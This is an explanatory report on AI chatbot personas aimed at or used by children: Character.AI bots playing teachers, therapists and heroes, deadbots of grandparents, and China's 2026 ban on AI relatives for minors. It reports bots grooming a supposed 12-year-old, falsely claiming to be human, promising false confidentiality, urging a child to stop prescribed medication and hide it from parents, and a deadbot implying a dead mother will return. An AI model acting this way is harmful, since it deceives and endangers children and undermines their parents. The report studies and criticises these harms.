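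Most of the figures that children trust, such as grandmothers and teachers, don't belong to any company, so no company can object when a chatbot plays them. Meta's chatbots will play a grandmother who loves poodles if a user asks for one. In one of the Journal's later tests, Meta AI played a track coach in a romantic relationship with a middle-school student. It said they were "playing with fire" but continued the role-play.

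## Teachers, therapists and heroes played by Character.AI bots

Nobody owns the role of teacher or therapist, so any Character.AI user could give a bot either title. In September 2025, two American campaign groups reported that bots on the platform had drawn supposed children, played by adults, into romance, secrecy and dangerous medical decisions. The groups counted 669 harmful replies, a total that is hard to interpret. But young users had already been complaining that bots playing parents, siblings and friends kept turning romantic.

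### Five invented children

In *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, by ParentsTogether Action with the child safety group Heat Initiative, adult researchers opened accounts for five fictional children. Olivia, 12, wants to be an artist. Emma, 13, loves Star Wars and has autism and depression. Amir, 14, has just moved to a new state and has few friends. River, also 14, recently came out as nonbinary. Connor, 15, is a sports fan whose father has lost his job. Each account gave the child's age except Olivia's, which said 13, the platform's minimum. In the chats, she told each bot she was 12.

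The researchers picked ten bots likely to appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each bot for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They then held longer conversations with the bots that offered their own ideas, could follow and suggest topics, and asked about the user. Of the 50 bots, 26 met these criteria: five for Olivia, seven for Emma, five each for Amir and River, and four for Connor.

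The groups report spending about 50 hours with 50 bots. The researchers stopped after the first 15 minutes with 24 of them, so the other 26 must have averaged about an hour and 40 minutes each. Nearly nine-tenths of the time therefore went to bots that the researchers had selected for being good at conversation.

The researchers counted every reply with harmful content as one instance, whatever its length:

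| Category | Harmful replies | Share | Examples of what counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% | Simulated sexual activity, flirting, excessive praise |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% | Claiming to be human, asking for more time together |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% | Threats, dangerous suggestions, offers of drugs |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% | Unqualified advice, comments that could worsen depression |
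| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% | Slurs, failing to challenge a stereotype |

### What the bots did with their roles

The art-teacher bot, Mr Miller, was supposed to be 34. He offered to show Olivia drawing techniques if she promised not to tell her classmates, then took her to his office and closed the door. After swearing her to secrecy again, he said he had romantic feelings for her. The platform's filter blocked an attempt to start a sexual scene but allowed everything that led up to it. When Olivia stopped replying, she received several emails urging her to come back.

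Playing a teacher gave the chatbot a pretext for flirting. Teachers have ordinary reasons to praise a pupil's work and see her alone, so a 12-year-old could see the early steps as kindness.

Bots in medical roles falsely claimed to be human. Emma told one called Autism Therapist that she had lied to her parents so she could visit a man she had met online, and it praised her plan. A human therapist might have had a legal duty to report this. When Emma asked whether the therapist was real, it claimed to be a person with years of training and a degree in economics. Lesbian Hotline, whose profile described it as a therapist, told Emma that she could change her sexual orientation, then said that it was not a therapist but a human woman called Charlotte. A dermatologist bot also claimed to be human after giving medical advice.

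In later tests, therapist bots also made false promises. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes one that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The Consumer Federation of America, which ran the tests with PIRG's education fund, found that all five chatbots falsely said conversations were confidential. Under Character.AI's policy, the company collects chats and may share users' data with third parties. A language model playing a therapist is likely to promise confidentiality without being instructed to lie, because real therapists make that promise.

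Some roles were even more misleading. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls finding bots that romanticised suicide in role-play even though their profiles advertised skill in suicide prevention. One character discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line.

Bots playing heroes gave medical advice without claiming expertise. Emma told a bot playing Rey, the Star Wars heroine, that she took medication for depression. The bot said she was too young for it, encouraged her to stop although a doctor had prescribed it, and coached her on hiding this from her parents. Emma had no reason to think that Rey knew about medicine. Nobody has tested whether a 13-year-old would still act on a heroine's advice, but she might, much as younger children acted on what the motherly figure told them about the marsupial.

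The bot playing the Doctor, the time traveller from *Doctor Who*, told River that the two of them had once been in love and that he used to hit River, then promised not to do it again. None of this comes from the series. The model seems to have invented the history because it suited the scene, as with Grandma's goldfish, but this invention presented violence as part of a romance that could resume.

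Several bots also undermined the children's parents. A boyfriend bot planned a fake wedding invitation to get River's parents out of town. A bot playing Gwen Stacy, a superhero from the Spider-Man stories, gave Amir tips on sneaking his phone into school so they could talk more. Bots also questioned the judgement of adults who said the bots were AI. One playing the American football star Patrick Mahomes did this when Connor told it that his mother had said it was AI.

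In March 2025, Character.AI had introduced an optional weekly email that showed parents how long their child had spent on the platform and with which characters. Teenagers had to switch it on, and the option didn't come up when ParentsTogether Action's researchers created the children's accounts. A parent who read the email might not have been alarmed, because it listed characters by name and would have shown Olivia's mother that her daughter had been talking to an art teacher.

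### What the count leaves out

No one knows whether a real Emma would have believed that the therapist was human, or would have stopped taking her medication. Adults wrote everything the children said, and they gave each child a difficulty, such as loneliness or bullying, that might make a chatbot more appealing. That was a reasonable way to look for danger, but it makes the results a poor guide to an average teenager's experience.

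The researchers acknowledge that they steered some conversations. Connor brought up guns and asked whether Mahomes wanted a beer. Amir suggested that a homework bot pretend to be a school friend when it messaged him, so that his parents wouldn't worry. In other cases, the bot introduced the danger. When Emma mentioned her medication, Rey asked whether she had tried skipping it, and Mr Miller closed the door. The total of 669 combines both kinds of reply, although a bot that raises a dangerous idea is more worrying than one that goes along with it.

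The total also gives heavy weight to long scenes. Thirty flirtatious replies in one conversation count as 30 harms, while a single piece of advice to stop taking medication counts as one. ParentsTogether Action does not report how many replies the bots gave in total, so readers cannot calculate what proportion were harmful. Three of the bots it quotes, the dermatologist and two playing the celebrities Timothée Chalamet and Chappell Roan, are missing from its list of the 50 bots it tested.

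The choice of bots also affected the results. The list includes "Prince Ben (your boyfriend)", "ISFP boyfriend" and "Enticed Stepsister", so grooming was unsurprisingly the largest category. A teenager could find these bots as easily as the researchers did, and the platform should not have offered them to a 12-year-old. But they provide little evidence about whether bots playing teachers or heroes tend to turn romantic.

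The study most needed a comparison group, such as the same conversations with a plain assistant or with the same bots on adult accounts. The closest bot to a plain assistant was Your Homework Helper, which helped Amir with an essay and refused to buy him alcohol. It then told him that "gummies", apparently containing cannabis, were fairly safe, and suggested that his friends find someone over 18 to buy them. It also messaged him about jokes when he left. Since even a homework bot behaved this way, the platform's model and design probably explain much of the harm, and the bot's role may mainly affect its form.

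Both groups campaign on child safety and wanted Character.AI limited to adults, so a high count helps their case. But they also published full transcripts, so anyone who doubts the count can redo it. Their evidence is strongest in showing that researchers could get sexual role-play and advice to stop taking medication without technical tricks, even though both the account and the conversation indicated that the user was a minor.

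Character.AI replied that it was reviewing the findings but could not comment on the design of the tests because the groups had not consulted it. Before the tests, the company had described its protections for teenagers, including a separate model and better detection of harmful messages, in THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The filters stopped some explicit scenes, and one offered Emma a helpline when she mentioned self-harm. But when she used slang for self-harm, the bot playing Eeyore, the donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, said it sounded nice. Another filter stopped her from telling the therapist bot that she was 13 when it asked her age.

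### What young users wanted from the bots

Surveys show how many teenagers use this kind of chatbot but give less detail about how they use it. In the Common Sense Media survey that ParentsTogether Action cites, 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least several times a month. Torney (2025) told the US Senate in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* that about seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew.

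Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied what young people said to each other on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat platform. They analysed 4,172 self-introductions, along with 148 posts by under-18s about their characters and the features they wanted. They report that 50% of users were aged 13 to 17, but the total includes users who didn't state an age. Among those who did, the share was 74%.

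Of the under-18s, 59% had created at least one character. Many used the platform for interactive fiction, with a single "character" narrating a whole cast, and one teenager turned a plot into three books. They tended to switch characters as their moods and favourite shows changed instead of keeping one companion. Some wanted comfort, often from a figure they already loved. One user's favourite comfort bot during her period was Percy Jackson, the hero of a series of children's novels. Others based characters on people they knew, and one 17-year-old's favourite was a bot of their English teacher.

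Blake and colleagues group these motives into restoring emotional balance, exploring ideas, and working out one's identity. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* (Lopez and Taylor, 2026) found a similar mix of storytelling, entertainment and emotional support in 813 Reddit comments by fans, though the study was not specifically about minors.

Some of what ParentsTogether Action counted as harm is what young users asked for. A bot based on the pirate adventure *One Piece* called Emma weak and told her to stay out of the way, which the researchers counted as a mental health risk. Yet one of the young people on Discord complained that bots meant to be villains "will suddenly have morals", and others made bots that played toxic friends or tragic heroes so they could have a good cry. An insult from a pirate can be part of the game for a child who is enjoying it. But the same bot told Emma to prepare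 for a pirate's life by fasting, and she could follow that advice outside the game, just as she could stop taking her medication.

The young users' accounts supported what the campaigners said about romance. Blake and colleagues found that users often complained about bots making unwanted advances, including in role-plays where the user's character was a child or a relative. One described a foster-father bot that made advances towards a 16-year-old character who had come to him for comfort. Another said that sibling bots insisted on romance by claiming that the user's character was adopted. A third wrote, "in a perfect world the bots would not want to date you". These users had no reason to make Character.AI look bad, since they liked the product and wanted the company to fix it.

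Blake and colleagues attribute the problem to a model that leans towards romance, loses track of a character's description and has gaps in its moderation. If they are right, Mr Miller's behaviour may have had little to do with his role as a teacher. The model would have drifted towards romance in many roles, but here it was playing an adult whom a child would normally obey.

The young people's posts give less support to the fear that bots fool teenagers into thinking they are human. Most of these users talked about "bots" with limited memory and faulty filters, and many had written a character's instructions themselves. But these users were enthusiasts, who probably understood the platform better than a 13-year-old on her first visit. They also posted on the company's own public server, where anyone who wanted sexual role-play had good reason not to say so. The study therefore can't show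 how common such role-play was, only that some young people got it when they didn't want it.

In March 2025, users of the server ran a poll on the youngest age at which someone should use Character.AI unsupervised. Of about 4,000 voters, 57% chose 17, apparently the highest option.

### Teachers and historical figures in schools

Schools also use AI personas, usually for a narrower purpose. Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, has let pupils question simulated historical figures. The American company SchoolAI has offered a chatbot that plays Anne Frank, the Jewish diarist who died in a Nazi concentration camp at 15. In January 2025, the historian Henrik Schönemann tried the bot and criticised it for avoiding the question of who was responsible for her death and offering a hopeful lesson instead.

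Mr Miller's filters were too weak, but the Anne Frank bot seems to have been too cautious. Its designers may have told the model to stay positive with pupils, though this is a guess. That instruction would suit a maths tutor, but here it would explain why the bot made Anne Frank appear unwilling to blame the people who murdered her. A pupil who trusts the persona might take this for her real opinion. A plain assistant could be just as evasive without attributing the evasion to her.

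Classroom personas are still easier to defend than most of the bots on Character.AI. A lesson with an Anne Frank bot has a subject and an end, and the teacher can compare the bot's answers with her diary. The teacher can also use the bot's errors by asking pupils which of its claims Anne Frank could have made. A tutoring bot needs even less of a persona, since it can explain fractions without claiming to be anyone's teacher.

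There is little evidence on whether pupils learn more from an AI "Anne Frank" than from the same answers in a neutral voice. In the robot experiment, children solved a puzzle better with a peer than with a tutor, which suggests that an authoritative role is not always the most useful one. Young people seem to have their own ideas about how far a role should go. One Discord user in Blake and colleagues' study wanted characters to phone with reminders, but not the English teacher, because it might say it was bedtime when the user needed help with an essay.

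### The end of open-ended chat for minors

Fortune (2025) reported in late October that Character.AI would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took effect on 25 November, according to a guide from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which also mentions a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a company statement calling these steps "more conservative than our peers". Character.AI planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with the characters instead.

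Removing open-ended chat was close to what ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had demanded less than two months earlier, though the company was also facing lawsuits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old. The change protects children from the art teacher bot without requiring anyone to decide which roles are dangerous. It also took away the interactive stories that many of the young people on Discord had been writing, most of which did not involve teachers or therapists.

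The ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. In August 2025, the company did not verify anyone's age. Fortune reported that the company would introduce age checks along with the ban, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether a 14-year-old can still get through. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Kentucky's January 2026 lawsuit alleges that the platform lacks meaningful age verification and effective chat filters. The allegation may rest partly on how the platform worked before the ban.

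More than 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts belong to registered minors, according to bankruptcy figures in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). These figures don't settle how well the ban works either, because some of the accounts may be dormant and others may use only the features still open to teenagers. The count also leaves out children who registered as adults, the group that matters most for judging the ban.

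The therapist bots had promised privacy, but the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' chat histories up for sale with the platform, including conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters. After 42 attorneys general objected, the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million from a firm called Smirks and Pangs. Disney, whose characters the platform had removed at its demand, successfully bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

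The new owner will not receive under-18s' accounts or data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves it, the buyer will receive adults' chats, and probably those of any child whom the company has recorded as an adult.

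## AI versions of dead grandparents

An AI grandmother copies a real woman whom the child's family knew, unlike the art teacher that Character.AI's users invented. Amazon advertised such a copy by showing a dead grandmother's voice reading a book to her grandson. The start-up 2wai advertised one by showing a boy growing up with an avatar that made up new things for his grandmother to say. Amazon's version is much easier to defend because the words came from a book. Nobody seems to have studied how either would affect a bereaved child, so the evidence comes mostly from adults who use deadbots and from research on children's grief.

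### A familiar voice reading a book

At a conference in Las Vegas in June 2022, Amazon played a video in which a boy asks, "Alexa, can Grandma finish reading me 'The Wizard of Oz'?" Alexa agrees, and the boy hears his grandmother's voice. Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, said the system could copy a voice from less than a minute of recording (Allyn, 2022, *Amazon’s Alexa could soon speak in a dead relative’s voice*). *Alexa Deepfakes Deceased Grandmother’s Voice to Read to a Child* (2022) reports that the industry standard was hours of audio.

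A minute of speech, perhaps 150 words, can be enough to copy how someone sounded, but it reveals almost nothing about what they believed or remembered. Amazon's demonstration didn't need that information because Alexa was reading L. Frank Baum's words. The boy could be wrong only about who was reading, and he had some clues. *Amazon’s plan for Alexa to mimic anyone’s voice raises fears* (Mellor, 2022) describes how he asked Alexa for Grandma, and Alexa answered in its default robotic voice before switching to hers. The switch makes Grandma's voice seem like one of Alexa's features.

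Amazon would not say when it might launch the feature, and there seem to be no reports that it ever did.

### Charlie's grandmother

2wai released its advertisement on 11 November 2025, according to Katie Couric Media's *Swipe To Live Forever*. In it, a pregnant woman talks to an avatar of her dead mother on her phone. She says the baby is kicking, and the avatar suggests humming to him. The Express Tribune's *AI app 2Wai lets users create interactive avatars of deceased loved ones* (2025) describes a later scene in which the avatar reads a bedtime story. The avatar also asks the boy, Charlie, about a crush as he walks home from school. Years later, he shows it a scan of his own unborn child.

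According to GamesBeat's *2wai enables consumers to create digital twin AI avatars*, the real app was already in early access on iPhones, and users could make an avatar of themselves for free in three minutes. They could add photographs and videos, tell the avatar stories and clone their voice. 2wai advertised an avatar that "even shares the same memories", though three minutes is little time to capture a person's memories.

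Mason Geyser, 2wai's chief executive, defended the advertisement in an interview for Baxter's *If you could speak to your dead grandmother forever, would you?*. He said the company had made it controversial on purpose, to start a debate. His more serious argument was that an avatar could pass on family stories. His grandmother told him the same stories that she had told his father and sister, and now that she has died, his children won't hear them from her. But Geyser said he wouldn't want the relationship that Charlie has, in which the boy talks to the avatar about his crush, so he was defending a more limited product than the one in his advertisement.

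Geyser promised that 2wai would never delete a grandmother's avatar because a family had stopped paying. The company planned instead to cover its costs and make a profit by charging for time spent talking to avatars, which would give it a reason to keep Charlie talking. 2wai had raised $5 million before the advertisement, but there seem to be no later reports on what became of the company.

### Words she never said

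When the avatar advises Charlie about his crush, whom his grandmother never met, he hears an opinion she never expressed. *Generative Ghosts* (2024), by Morris and Brubaker, is named after systems like this, which produce new content instead of repeating what a person said while alive.

Even adults can find it hard to tell what the AI has invented from what really happened. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a deadbot for at least a month, half of them to an imitation of a grandparent. A 29-year-old woman showed her AI grandmother an old photograph. It replied that the day had been windy, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't tell whether she had forgotten this or the system had invented it.

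The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward uses the term "mnemonic distortion" for the harm done when details invented by an AI become part of how a mourner remembers the dead person, according to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026). Ward compares this to reading a biography that mixes facts with unmarked inventions, where the parts the reader recognises make the rest believable. A photograph doesn't carry this risk because it adds no new claims. Ward accepts that human memory is already unreliable, and says the added risk depends on how companies design these systems.

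Charlie has no memories of his grandmother, so most of what he knows about her could come from the avatar. His mother could tell him when it says something his grandmother would never have said, but his mother talks to the avatar too, and it may be changing her own memories.

A child might also keep trusting the avatar after obvious mistakes, because an elderly persona makes them easy to excuse. One man in Li and Lan's study attributed his AI uncle's memory lapses to old age, although for other users such mistakes broke the illusion.

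2wai lets users restrict an avatar to things the person actually said. This helps, but a real quote can still mislead in a new context. If Charlie's grandmother once told her daughter "I'm so proud of you", and the avatar says it to Charlie about a school prize, he will think she is proud of him. It would be safer to play the original recording and tell him who she was talking to.

A system can also talk about the dead person in the third person instead of speaking as them. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 adults try both in text chats of about 20 minutes each. GPT-4 wrote the replies from the participants' descriptions, and a researcher checked them. Participants preferred the first-person version for its immediacy but worried about relying on it too much. They often ignored the difference, and cared more about whether a reply felt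 right than whether it was accurate. If adults respond this way, speaking in the third person may do little to protect a child.

### Sam and the Paren't app

In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), the Cambridge researchers Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagined three products, including Paren't, an app for grieving children. In their scenario, a dying mother, Anna, uses it to leave a deadbot of herself for her son, Sam. She has been ill since he was four. She uploads messages, photographs and recordings, and trains the deadbot by adjusting its replies. She and her husband, John, shield Sam from how serious her illness is.

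Anna dies when Sam is eight. After the funeral, John tells him that she has gone to a better place but that he can chat with her online whenever he wants. The app seems to comfort Sam, and John doesn't notice that some replies confuse the boy. When Sam refers to his mother in the past tense, the deadbot corrects him: "Mom will always be there for you." Later it starts describing an in-person meeting with him.

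The scenario is fictional, but a language model playing a loving mother could easily promise to see her son soon, much as the therapist bots promised confidentiality.

China has banned virtual relatives for minors, and Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend limiting deadbots to adults. They argue that telling children that a deadbot is AI and warning them of the risks might not be enough, though they want more research on what the age limit should be. In 2024, they knew of no deadbot service aimed at children, but most AI services that could produce a deadbot had no age limits. An age limit only for specialist services would miss many users, since 17 of the 26 people in Li and Lan's study had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot.

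They also want consent from the person the deadbot imitates and the person who will talk to it. In another of their scenarios, a dying man secretly makes a deadbot for his adult children. His daughter later asks the company to switch it off, but the company refuses because her father paid for 20 years in advance. Since companies would struggle to verify a dead person's consent, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose asking relatives questions, such as whether they ever discussed how the person wanted to be remembered. This is realistic but weak, because a relative who wants the deadbot can ignore the question and continue.

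A child's consent is an even harder problem. Anna agreed to the deadbot, but nobody asked Sam, and an eight-year-old who misses his mother is unlikely to refuse. Parents make many decisions for their children, including about medical treatment, but a doctor can usually tell them how the treatment has worked for other children, whereas John had only the app's advertising to go on.

The third proposal is a dignified way to retire deadbots. Companies would delete them at the family's request or after long disuse, and users would have a meaningful way to say goodbye. A child could experience the deletion as a second death. Children can become attached even to robots that don't imitate anyone. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) describes a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept their reading robot after the children had outgrown it. A company could soften the loss by retiring the persona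 but giving the family the original recordings. Sam might lose interest in the deadbot at nine and still want to hear his mother's real voice at 15.

### What children understand about death

To understand death, a child has to grasp several ideas, including that it is permanent, that the body stops working and that everyone dies. In a 1984 review, the psychologists Mark Speece and Sandor Brent concluded that most children understand all three between the ages of five and seven. A four-year-old could therefore take an AI grandmother's replies as a sign that she has come back. The deadbot tells Sam that his mother will return, although he is old enough to know that she can't.

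Children who know that a dead person's body has stopped working may still think the mind goes on. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska cite research by the psychologist Jesse Bering and colleagues suggesting that even very young children believe this, before any religion has taught them to. An AI grandmother that says she misses a child would fit that belief. Many families also tell children that a dead grandparent is watching over them, but an AI version can answer the child's questions too.

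Talking to the dead can be a normal part of grief. In *Continuing Bonds* (1996), Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued that mourners normally keep a lasting connection with the person they have lost. Older theories had expected them to detach themselves. Silverman and her colleagues had studied school-age children who had lost a parent, and found that they kept up a bond through dreams, memories, belongings and talking to the parent. The children's picture of the parent also changed as they grew up.

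Supporters of deadbots can reasonably cite this research, but it doesn't show that a child needs a reply from the dead relative. A boy who wonders what Grandma would have said has to use what he knows about her, and perhaps ask his mother. A deadbot answers the question for him and may get it wrong. It might also keep his idea of her from changing, or change it in ways that have nothing to do with her.

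According to research reviewed in *Mental Health Professionals' Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children* (2025), children also cope better when adults tell them about a parent's illness and prepare them for what is coming, and when a caring adult remains in their life. By this standard, Anna and John made their worst mistake before Sam saw the app.

### No studies of bereaved children

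There seems to be no study of bereaved children who use deadbots. *Mental Health Professionals' Views* notes that researchers had yet to test the psychological effects of such systems. The only person under 18 in Li and Lan's study was a 17-year-old who talked to an imitation of a celebrity. At least one researcher, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington, built a simulation of his late father for his children, according to the encyclopedia article *Deadbot*. But even a detailed account of one family would be weak evidence of how other children might react.

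The nearest thing to evidence is the opinion of people who work with grieving children. *Mental Health Professionals' Views* surveyed 294 professionals in the United States, including psychologists, nurses and specialists who support children in hospital. About 93% agreed that an AI likeness of a dead parent could help a grieving child if the parent had given permission and helped prepare the material. About 56% thought it could suit children aged five to ten, and 28% thought it could suit preschoolers.

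When the question was about losing a parent to cancer, however, 49% said the technology should not be available at all. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that 49% thought it appropriate. Those who were open to it would all introduce it while the parent was still alive. They may have been picturing something a parent and child make together.

Such a large drop in support suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey was also open to anyone who said they were a children's mental health professional with relevant experience, and the researchers had limited ways to check. They discarded 63 of the 357 responses as duplicates or unreliable. They advised professionals to rely on traditional methods until researchers know more.

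### Comfort, family memory and a parent's wish

The best argument for deadbots is that they comfort people. Most of Li and Lan's participants reported emotional relief. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the AI version felt like being forgiven. "I know it is not real," she said, but it still made her feel better. Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who used chatbots. Xygkou told Undark (2024) that most had talked to the chatbots for less than a year, to get through the worst of their grief.

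These adults chose to use a chatbot, knew what it was and could stop. Li and Lan also recruited people who were already using deadbots, so they probably missed many who had tried one and hated it. A seven-year-old might feel just as comforted by an AI grandmother's forgiveness, but only because he believes his grandmother has forgiven him. When he understands that she never spoke to him, he could lose that comfort and feel deceived by whoever gave him the app. Children usually get over the truth about Santa quickly, but in that case they are not also grieving for a real person.

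Geyser's argument about family stories is stronger, but it doesn't require an avatar that invents things. HereAfter AI, which Manning and colleagues mention, markets a service that lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. A child could ask how Grandma met Grandpa and hear her own account, though a system like this couldn't help Charlie with his crush.

A dying parent's wish to stay in a child's life also deserves respect. A clinical psychologist interviewed by Baxter says many of her dying patients write letters or record videos for birthdays and weddings. She advises them to leave more for the early years and then give the family space, rather than leave a message for an 80th birthday. A deadbot can keep producing new replies indefinitely. Anna could approve the replies she heard while training it, but not the ones it will give Sam at 15 about girlfriends,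 drugs or his father's new wife.

Recordings give young children much of the benefit of a deadbot without inventing words for the dead person. The case against deadbots is weaker for older teenagers, who are more like the adults in these studies. A 17-year-old who asks a chatbot to talk like her grandfather probably understands what she is doing. She could still come to depend on it, so it's a good idea for a parent to ask her about it.

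### When the parent is still alive

A voice clone can also read to a child whose parent is away or working nights. *Alexa Deepfakes Deceased Grandmother's Voice* compares Amazon's demonstration to a feature from a Japanese toymaker. The product was probably Takara Tomy's Coemo, a speaker that reads stories in a synthetic copy of a parent's voice.

Most objections to deadbots don't apply to an AI clone of a living parent that reads stories to a child. The parent can agree to the clone, choose the book and switch the clone off. The clone doesn't confuse the child about death, and a child who wonders whether Dad really read the story can ask him.

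The clone still can't replace reading together, because a parent who reads aloud also stops to answer questions and talk about the pictures. The experiments with Dora and Elinor suggest that these exchanges help children learn. A toymaker could add a language model so that the clone can answer too, but it could then also make promises the parent doesn't know about, such as a trip to the zoo.

Some open-ended toys on Amazon offered to copy a parent's voice. Such a toy could be more dangerous than the talking panda that explained how to light a match, because children tend to believe familiar people. A parent who only wants the child to hear a familiar voice at bedtime can record herself reading the book.

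## China's ban on AI relatives for minors, and other limits on roles

Since 15 July 2026, China has banned companies from offering children AI relatives, such as a grandmother, even if the child's parents want one. The ban is part of the country's first rules on AI companions. It is a role limit, a rule on which personas an AI system may play, or for whom. Role limits make most sense when the persona itself is the danger, as with a dead relative or a fake doctor, and do much less about a chatbot that behaves badly whatever role it plays.

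### What the Chinese rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interactive services on 10 April 2026. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services* (2026), they cover AI services for the public in China that imitate a human's personality, way of thinking and style of communication and involve continuing emotional interaction. This includes care, companionship and support by text, image, audio or video.

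Companies may not provide anyone under 18 with virtual relatives, virtual partners or other "virtual intimate relationships". They may provide minors with other services covered by the rules, such as an AI friend, but need consent from a parent or guardian if the child is under 14.

Companies must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to block particular characters, receive safety alerts and see a summary of how their child uses the service.

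Other rules apply to users of all ages. Companies must make clear that the user is talking to AI, stop promptly when the user asks to leave, and remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. In the full translation, the two-hour reminder applies to everyone, and dependent users get an extra warning that AI is generating the replies. But Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* both describe the reminder as a measure for users who seem dependent.

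The rules exempt customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where the service involves no continuing emotional interaction, so an educational chatbot that also acts as a friend to pupils is not exempt.

If a company refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, regulators order it to stop the service and may also fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum fine doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for a company the size of ByteDance, so the power to stop a service matters far more.

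### The ban moved from the old to the young

The draft rules were almost the opposite of the final ones, which allow AI relatives for elderly users but not for minors. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's consultation notice on the Interim Measures (2025) proposed that companies should not simulate the relatives of elderly users. The draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's explicit consent, and it made no exception for AI relatives. A 75-year-old widow could not have talked to an AI version of her husband, even though her ten-year-old grandson could have done so with his parents' consent.

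There seems to be no official explanation for this reversal. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Main Lines of Regulation and Compliance Boundaries for Anthropomorphic AI Interaction*, describe the final approach to older people as encouragement combined with constraint. Companies may develop companions for them but must warn them of the risks and respond to their requests for help. But the draft also encouraged companions for older people, so this doesn't explain why officials dropped the ban on simulated relatives. Perhaps they decided that a lonely adult should be free to choose one.

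The final rules also added childcare to the uses of these services the state encourages. The government evidently objects to certain relationships between children and AI, not to AI companionship for children in general.

An official from the internet regulator cited concerns about minors' mental well-being, data security and bias, according to CGTN (2026). Chinese scholars have mostly warned about dependence. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, told a Chinese magazine that investing emotionally in these services could weaken people's ability to resolve conflicts and form deep relationships, Sixth Tone reports. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the psychologist Wang Zhechen says children and older adults become attached more easily because AI is always available, patient and compliant.

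Xinhua also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which more than a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI. This figure is worrying, but it doesn't show that AI caused the withdrawal, since children may turn to chatbots because they find people difficult. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of a chat app called Zhumengdao over content that harmed minors. *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement* (Dong and Wang, 2026) cites reports that the app had encouraged a ten-year-old girl to injure herself.

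These reasons support limiting any persona that keeps a child talking, but they don't explain what is special about relatives, and they barely address the problem of an AI grandmother who invents memories. A separate draft on "digital humans", published in April 2026, comes closer to addressing these issues. According to Duan and colleagues, it covers whose identity an AI takes on, with rules on using people's faces and voices and on the interests of the dead. GDN Online reports that it would also ban virtual intimate relationships for under-18s.

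### Grandmother, Santa, a cartoon hero and a teacher

The Interim Measures name relatives and partners but no other trusted figures, so whether they apply to most other personas depends on what counts as "continuing emotional interaction". Dong and Wang call emotional interaction a highly abstract concept. They suggest looking for four signs, though a service would not need to show all of them: the conversations continue over time, the system adapts to the individual user, its replies go beyond the task to offer comfort or companionship, and its main purpose is the relationship.

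The table applies the rules to personas like those in earlier sections, as if companies offered them in China.

| Persona | For a child of 10 | For a teenager of 16 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead grandmother who chats every evening | Banned | Banned | Wording of the rules |
| Santa on one short call | Not covered | Not covered | Interpretation |
| Santa who remembers the child and gets in touch | Parent must consent | Allowed in minors' mode | Interpretation |
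| Cartoon hero as a daily friend | Parent must consent | Allowed in minors' mode | Interpretation |
| Cartoon hero as a girlfriend or boyfriend | Banned | Banned | Wording of the rules |
| Teacher who only explains fractions | Not covered | Not covered | Wording of the rules |
| Teacher who also offers comfort and friendship | Parent must consent | Allowed in minors' mode | Interpretation |

The ban on virtual relatives applies whether the relative is living or dead, real or invented. It would cover Sam's mother in the Paren't scenario, an AI copy of a father who is working abroad, and a made-up grandmother who loves poodles. Amazon's demonstration is harder to classify, because a cloned voice that only reads *The Wizard of Oz* probably isn't interacting with the child, but a strict regulator might see a nightly story in Grandma's voice as companionship. A service that only plays a grandmother's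 recorded answers has a stronger case for exemption, because it doesn't imitate how she thought.

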